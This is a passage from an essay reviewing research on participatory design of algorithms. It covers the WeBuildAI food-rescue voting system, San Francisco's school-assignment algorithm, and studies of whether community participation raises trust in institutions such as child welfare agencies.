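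Even harmless studies take up people's time. *Beyond the Individual* (Zent, Yong and colleagues, 2025) asked members of four online communities how they wanted researchers to treat them. Lane Rasberry, a Wikipedia editor, organiser and researcher, said more researchers want access to the community than it has time for. Others complained of researchers "picking the same brains". Researchers on one project planned to survey 100,000 Wikipedia members and found partway through that they couldn't reach that many, so volunteers had spent time on it for little return.

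Participants in several of these communities also asked how research by outsiders differed from research by their own members. Many assumed that insiders wanted to help the community and thought that organisers were more answerable if something went wrong. This fits the suspicions in the child welfare workshops, where people wanted to know whom the researchers were working for.

Shared goals also have a drawback. Participants worried that critical findings would cause harm. Some members of a recovery website discussed how to stay positive if research showed that the site didn't help people stay sober. Researchers who are close to a community could face the same pressure when they study algorithms. If they found that a risk score protected children, parents who opposed the score might feel betrayed, but the finding could still be right.

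### Learning from go-betweens

Many researchers who build statistical models never meet the people affected. In *Bridging Research and Practice Through Conversation*, Russo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe an attempt to reduce this distance. Over three years, their group interviewed more than 20 practitioners, including social workers, a lawyer and a former government minister, without any particular study in mind. They gave the practitioners control over the content of blog posts about the interviews. They avoided using the interviews as research data, because they hadn't asked for consent to do so.

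The researchers came to expect slower results. One wrote that there was no reason to believe a few months or years would be enough to do research that helps a community. Several had worried about approaching strangers or using language that might demean the people they hoped to help. But the paper consists of the researchers' reflections on their own experience, so it can't show whether anyone else felt better represented.

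Russo and colleagues treated practitioners as representatives of community organisations and a point of contact with marginalised people. This might work well for a refugee charity that its clients trust, but in child welfare, families may fear the practitioner. A caseworker in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops said that many white social workers have "no knowledge of the suffering" of the people they serve. But the workers in those workshops agreed with parents more often than the researchers had expected, though they may have been unusually critical of their own agencies. A researcher who interviewed only workers couldn't know how closely their views matched those of parents.

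### Trust before and after a workshop

Zent and colleagues measured whether workshops changed trust between a community and the researchers. Sixty-four people took part in nine two-hour online workshops. They came from Wikipedia, the history forum r/AskHistorians, the addiction recovery site InTheRooms and CaringBridge, where patients and carers post health updates. Before and after the workshops, participants chose the main type of trust they thought existed between their community and the university's research team.

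| Type of trust | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion: the partners don't trust each other | 2% | 2% |
| Neutral: they are still getting to know each other | 22% | 8% |
| Role-based: trust rests on a person's title or role | 15% | 5% |
| Functional: they work together for a set purpose, but mistrust may remain | 23% | 23% |
| Proxy: someone trusted invited them | 12% | 8% |
| Reflective: trust allows for mistakes, and they can talk through differences | 26% | 54% |

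The share of people who chose reflective trust roughly doubled after the two-hour workshops, which is encouraging for researchers willing to ask people how they want to be studied. But the two options that allow for mistrust (suspicion and functional trust) together made up 25 percent of answers both before and after. The workshops may therefore have won over people with no strong view of the researchers more than people who were wary of them. The published figures don't track individuals, though, so some people could have become less wary while others became more so.

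The study had no comparison group, and the researchers asked people to rate a relationship with the researchers themselves. The question came after the workshop and was apparently optional, so people who disliked the workshop may not have answered. Some participants had previously studied these communities as researchers and may have been easier to win over than ordinary members. The question was also about trust between the community and the research team, so a participant could choose "reflective" without feeling that the researchers understood or spoke for people like them.

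The results may not apply to people who are subject to algorithmic decisions. A Wikipedia editor can ignore a researcher and carry on editing, but a parent may worry that what she says will reach the agency. Zent and colleagues also chose communities that had worked with researchers before and were willing to do so again. The figures therefore leave out the developers of the Linux operating system, who had good reason to choose "suspicion" because the researchers' own university had harmed their community. Zent and colleagues had planned to include them, but their contact there advised against it because of that harm.

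## What participatory projects achieve and where they fall short

Participatory design gives people a share in the decisions about how an algorithm is designed, whereas in most workshops they give their opinions and somebody else designs it. Few projects have taken this as far as one at a food charity in Pittsburgh, where volunteers, donors and food pantries each built a small model of their own views. The project then combined the models' outputs by vote.

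### An algorithm built by vote

The charity 412 Food Rescue collects food that shops and canteens would otherwise throw away. When a donor calls, a dispatcher chooses a pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, one dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, so 20 percent of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to reduce the dispatchers' work and spread the food more fairly.

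Spreading the food fairly could mean longer drives. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient would favour organisations there. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI* (2019), asked 23 participants to settle this trade-off. They were staff, volunteers, donors and people who worked for recipient organisations. Over a year, the project went through five steps:

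1. The researchers chose the factors. They took those that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and that had reliable data, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the area a recipient serves, and how recently it had received a donation.
2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and said which of the two should get the food. Software then gave each factor a weight, so that adding up the weighted factors usually produced a higher score for the recipient the person had chosen.
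3. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule, deciding how many points each factor should earn.
4. These participants saw their two models without labels, along with cases where the models disagreed, and picked the one that represented them better. Ten picked the model the software had learned and five picked their own rule.
5. For each new donation, everyone's model ranks all the eligible recipients. A voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings, and a dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

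Under the Borda rule, a recipient earns one point for every other recipient ranked below it. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Suppose a staff member, a volunteer and a pantry worker have models that rank three possible recipients like this:

| | Staff member | Volunteer | Pantry worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
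| Shelter further away | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Distant pantry in a very poor area | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each recipient is somebody's first choice, so counting only first choices would produce a tie. The shelter wins under the Borda rule because nobody ranks it last.

But all except one of the participants thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46 percent of the vote to staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. With those weights, and no donor in the example, the top two totals become:

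Nearby pantry: (46 × 2) + (19 × 1) + (24 × 0) = 111

Shelter: (46 × 1) + (19 × 2) + (24 × 1) = 108

The nearby pantry, the staff member's favourite, now wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about where the food should go. A decision about voting power can therefore matter as much as the votes.

### What the food project achieved

Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. Dispatchers had sent about 5 percent of the donations to the half of the recipient organisations that received least, and the algorithm would have sent that half about 20 percent. Inequality, measured by a Gini index out of 100, would have fallen from 68 to 42. More food would have gone to poor areas, and the median trip would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

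These results come from a simulation, in which no volunteer turned down a trip and no dispatcher overruled the algorithm. They also cannot show that participation made the difference, because the researchers compared the algorithm with dispatchers and with random selection, but not with an algorithm designed by experts alone. An expert told to spread the food more evenly might have designed one that did just as well.

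The evidence on trust and fairness comes from interviews. All the participants said the charity's openness to different groups made them trust it and its algorithm more, or think them fairer. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had learned how hard the choices were. A volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complex decisions ended up trusting it "wholeheartedly".

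The staff had assumed that volunteers mainly wanted short drives, but they learned that some volunteers' models gave just as much weight to recipients' needs. They also discovered that they disagreed with one another about whether large or medium-sized organisations should come first.

One volunteer came to trust the charity less. She saw that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the two factors that mattered most to her, and concluded that the staff had different principles. She still thought the algorithm was fair because everyone had helped to make it.

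The conditions were unusually favourable. Participants had volunteered to help a charity they already worked with, and the people who interviewed them had built the system. Eight of the 23 missed the later sessions. More importantly, nobody took part as someone who eats the food. The researchers explain that the charity had no contact details for these clients, who generally didn't know where the food came from, so staff of recipient organisations spoke for them. The welfare experiments give some reason to doubt that others can speak for them well. The project shows that people with no background in programming can help to design an algorithm, but it doesn't show that taking part would win over a family that distrusts a child protection agency.

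### What a ranking can't express

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that ranking a fixed set of options gives people too little say, and some people less than others. Their main example is San Francisco, where families could rank as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked. From 2011, an algorithm matched children to the schools their families preferred, as far as places allowed, giving some children priority and breaking ties by lottery. The school district hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. But the schools remained segregated, and in 2018 the district's board voted to redesign the system.

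Families did not have an equal voice because some could make much better use of a ranking than others. Parents spent a lot of time visiting schools and searching disorganised websites. Many asked their friends, and well-off white parents said people they knew strongly preferred the same few schools. A family with no car might leave a good school off its list because no school bus went there, and its ranking would then look like a preference for a worse school.

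Ranking schools didn't give families enough of a voice, because some of what they wanted wasn't on the list. A council of African American parents asked for high-quality programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities for a good education. They couldn't express this by ranking existing schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have been heavily segregated. Similarly, parents in the child welfare workshops could have voted on how a risk model should treat old jail records, but not on spending the model's budget on housing.

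A defender of preference methods can reply that the Pittsburgh food project asked participants to consider what should count for everybody, whereas San Francisco parents ranked schools for their own children. Robertson and Salehi partly agree. They suggest that families could weight factors such as distance or language programmes, and they cite WeBuildAI as an example of letting people influence a system's parameters. They also accept that preferences can help build trust where people have fairly equal power and resources.

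A defender of voting could argue that a vote is harder to ignore than a discussion. Amsterdam's officials could carry on despite advice to stop, but a voting rule counts every ballot. Discussions are also unequal, since they favour people who are confident and have time to attend. A ballot can include a "none of these" option for voters who reject all the choices.

These are good replies to the complaint about inequality, but they don't fully answer the complaint about insufficiency, because someone still has to decide which options people vote on. In Pittsburgh, the researchers chose the factors, and the charity had already decided it wanted an algorithm. The way researchers ask can also affect the answer. When one staff member wrote her own rule, she favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. Robertson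 and Salehi therefore propose that people discuss the options and their consequences before voting.

### How often participants decide

Most participatory projects give people less influence than the Pittsburgh one did. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods.

| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
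|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Influence the model, such as its features or thresholds | 8 |
| Help to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Take part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Rule out the use of AI | 0 |

In 74 of the projects, the project leaders chose who took part. Of the 68 that used methods such as interviews and surveys to find out what people wanted, 57 involved people only once.

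The zero in the table partly reflects how the researchers found the projects. If participants had persuaded a team not to use AI, the team would probably have had no AI system to write a paper about. The other figures are more informative, because the selection did not exclude projects that let people influence the model.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Many wanted to give participants more power but lacked time or money, or had managers with other priorities. Academics needed to publish quickly. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing.

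A newer collection looks more encouraging. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) gathered 131 projects, mostly from public, civic and humanitarian work. Communities led 39 of them, people helped with the design in 26, and people took part in governance in 22. Only six were public consultations. But the collection included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, which rules out much of what Delgado and colleagues found. Mushkani therefore warns against using the figures to estimate how common each type is. They do show that more ambitious forms of participation exist. Even so, only nine projects recorded any participation in developing the model, compared with 85 in defining the problem.

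The people an algorithm is used to assess are often the hardest to involve. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who organise participation in machine learning projects. These organisers usually prioritised a system's intended users, such as the doctors who would use a diagnostic tool, and often found it difficult to involve others, such as patients. In child protection, that would mean consulting call screeners and leaving out families.

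Participants may also help design a tool that nobody uses for long. For *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) interviewed five researchers with experience of participatory AI. Three said the tools they had made for nonprofits were no longer in use. In some cases the researchers had moved to another university, and in others the nonprofit had changed how it collected data. The nonprofits sometimes gained in other ways, such as through funding or better records, but a parent who gave up several evenings to improve a tool might not think that was enough.

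### Does taking part raise trust?

Studies from 2026 have begun to measure trust before and after people take part, but mostly for chatbots.

*Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop where 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic people aged 18 to 24 designed features for chatbots that offer mental health support. Among 12 participants, average trust in AI chatbots fell from 3.33 to 2.92 out of 5, while their general attitude to AI improved from 3.23 to 3.59. The group was so small that five people lowering their answers by one point would account for the whole fall in trust. Participants may have become more interested in AI while learning why a chatbot might be unsafe to confide in, in which case the fall in trust was arguably a success.

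In *Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (2026), older people helped design a voice chatbot for their community and felt more confident immediately afterwards. However, only 25 of the 35 people who attended completed the survey, and the other ten may have been the most apprehensive. *AI and Collective Decisions* surveyed participants before and after its experiment but measured trust in the process only afterwards, so it can't show whether that trust changed.

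None of these studies involved an official decision about the participants, so we still don't know whether helping to design an agency's algorithm makes claimants trust the agency more.

### Can participation manufacture consent?

Some critics think participation can do harm by making a decision look democratic when it isn't. Kim and colleagues describe the charge of "participation washing", in which designers benefit at participants' expense and "manufacture consent" for decisions made undemocratically. *The urban right to AI* (2026) similarly warns that institutions can use talk of participation to legitimise decisions without giving up any power. The worry is greater if officials see participation mainly as a way to build trust, because they could then count a project as a success even if it had changed nothing. Many researchers treat participation this way, according to a review discussed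 in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026).

A German study suggests that participation could work, at least on the general public. König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception*, ran two experiments with over 3,000 people in total. Participants repeatedly chose between two algorithms, or no algorithm at all, for predicting burglaries or skin cancer. The algorithms varied in cost, accuracy and transparency, and in whether the developers had involved the people concerned, by asking for either their opinions or their consent.

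Participants were more likely to choose an algorithm if its developers had involved people, but asking for consent had no more effect than asking for opinions. An agency that only wants public approval therefore has little reason to offer a veto, because consultation would win about as much support. It might not even need to consult, since participants preferred a tool that predicted 10 of every 100 burglaries to no tool, even if its developers had involved nobody and kept its workings secret.

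This evidence comes from Germany, where most people don't expect the police to use a crime prediction against them. People in heavily policed neighbourhoods might care much more about the difference between giving an opinion and giving consent.

The food project shows how participation could also make people more sympathetic to an institution. Participants who had struggled with the choices became more grateful to the charity. This is reasonable if the charity is doing its best with a hard problem. But a parent might sympathise with an agency's hard choices in the same way, even if the agency was treating her unfairly.

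Participation doesn't reliably produce consent, though. It made one Pittsburgh volunteer more critical of the charity, and it didn't win over Amsterdam's Participation Council. The more serious danger may be that officials can report that they consulted the community without mentioning what the community said. Two hours of participation could then be worse than none, because opponents would find it harder to argue that nobody was consulted.

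### Designing for people who distrust the institution

An agency that wants to involve people who distrust it has to make several choices before the first meeting. No study has compared different versions of the same project to see which choices work best. Particular cases or interviews support some of the advice below, and the rest is based only on argument.

The agency should start involving people before it has decided to build anything. In St. Paul, opponents succeeded partly because officials could still easily abandon the plan. *The Right to AI* (2025), which compares nine participatory projects, finds that early involvement can reveal cultural or ethical problems before they become hard to change, and that late consultation often feels tokenistic. Yet early involvement is unusual. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) describes most projects as consulting people in a single phase and leaving experts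 to define the problem. Starting early can also make it hard for people to judge a proposal, because there may be no model to examine yet. An agency could address this by meeting people at the start and again when it has test results.

Participants should also be able to refuse the system. There is no good evidence that a veto raises trust, and in the German experiments asking for consent did no better than asking for opinions. The case for a veto is instead that people haven't really shared in a decision if only one answer was possible. Someone who already distrusts an agency will probably assume that the answer is fixed, and the agency can't easily prove otherwise unless it promises in writing to stop if participants say no. But a panel of 15 people could block a tool that would have protected children, or approve one on behalf of thousands of families who never chose the panel, so its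 approval shouldn't replace anyone's right to contest their own case. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, an experiment with 1,213 American adults, features such as notices, hearings and explanations made government algorithms more acceptable.

It matters who invites people to take part. The organisers Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed relied heavily on existing relationships, and one called it "crucial" to have a trusted partner as convener. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that researchers always work "in the wake of" what their university has done to a community. Outsiders can sometimes earn trust themselves. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), cancer doctors at first saw the research team as representing the AI that might replace them, and the team spent months helping with the doctors' AI projects before they trusted it. All of this evidence comes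 from organisers and researchers, who may be wrong about why people agreed to take part.

A trusted convener can also lead people to trust an agency that hasn't earned it. If a parents' organisation sends the invitations but the agency chooses the questions, parents may feel that their own organisation has misled them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) similarly argues that citizens' assemblies lose credibility because their sponsors select the experts and frame the issue. The convener should therefore help choose the participants and the agenda, though again no experiment has tested whether this makes a difference.

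Payment affects who can afford to take part. Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that community organisations need money for their staff's time as well as for participants, and *The urban right to AI* adds that many projects depend on training, translation and sustained pay. The Pittsburgh participants got $10 an hour, while Kim and colleagues gave the AI researchers they interviewed $50 gift cards for an hour. The studies are six years apart, but the difference suggests whose time researchers tend to value more. Payment may not make people more trusting. One interviewee said that a stranger's offer of money can seem like "weird marketing research", and a parent might wonder whether an agency that pays her expects her to agree with it. Paying through an independent organisation might help, but this is a guess.

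Afterwards, the agency should tell participants what it did with their advice. The Pittsburgh dispatchers' screen showed how each group's models had ranked a recipient, and seven participants wanted still more detail, such as each group's first choice. People can check a report this specific. General reassurance is less promising, judging by the Belgian experiment that Biały and colleagues describe. A useful report would list the suggestions the agency rejected and why, and would later add any pilot results and whether the tool was still in use. The agency should publish the report even though it might well lower trust, as the staff's models did for one volunteer.

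The hardest choice is whether to let participants question the institution's own conduct. Wenzelburger, König and colleagues found in *Algorithms in the public sector why context matters* that people's acceptance of an algorithm depended strongly on their trust in the organisation using it, and much less on its performance. Accuracy mattered most in the German experiments on burglary and skin cancer, but participants there compared algorithms for the same purpose, so trust in the organisation gave them little reason to prefer one to another.

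If distrust of the agency is the main obstacle, a project that lets people adjust only the algorithm will not remove it. A child protection agency could instead let parents propose changes to its caseloads, to what investigators may do in a family's home, or to what it tells families about their scores. Parents and workers in the child welfare workshops asked for several changes of this kind, but no study has tested whether making them would lead families to accept an algorithm. Some families might trust the reformed agency and still not want the algorithm. The agency would then know that they objected to the algorithm itself, and the families would still benefit from the reforms.
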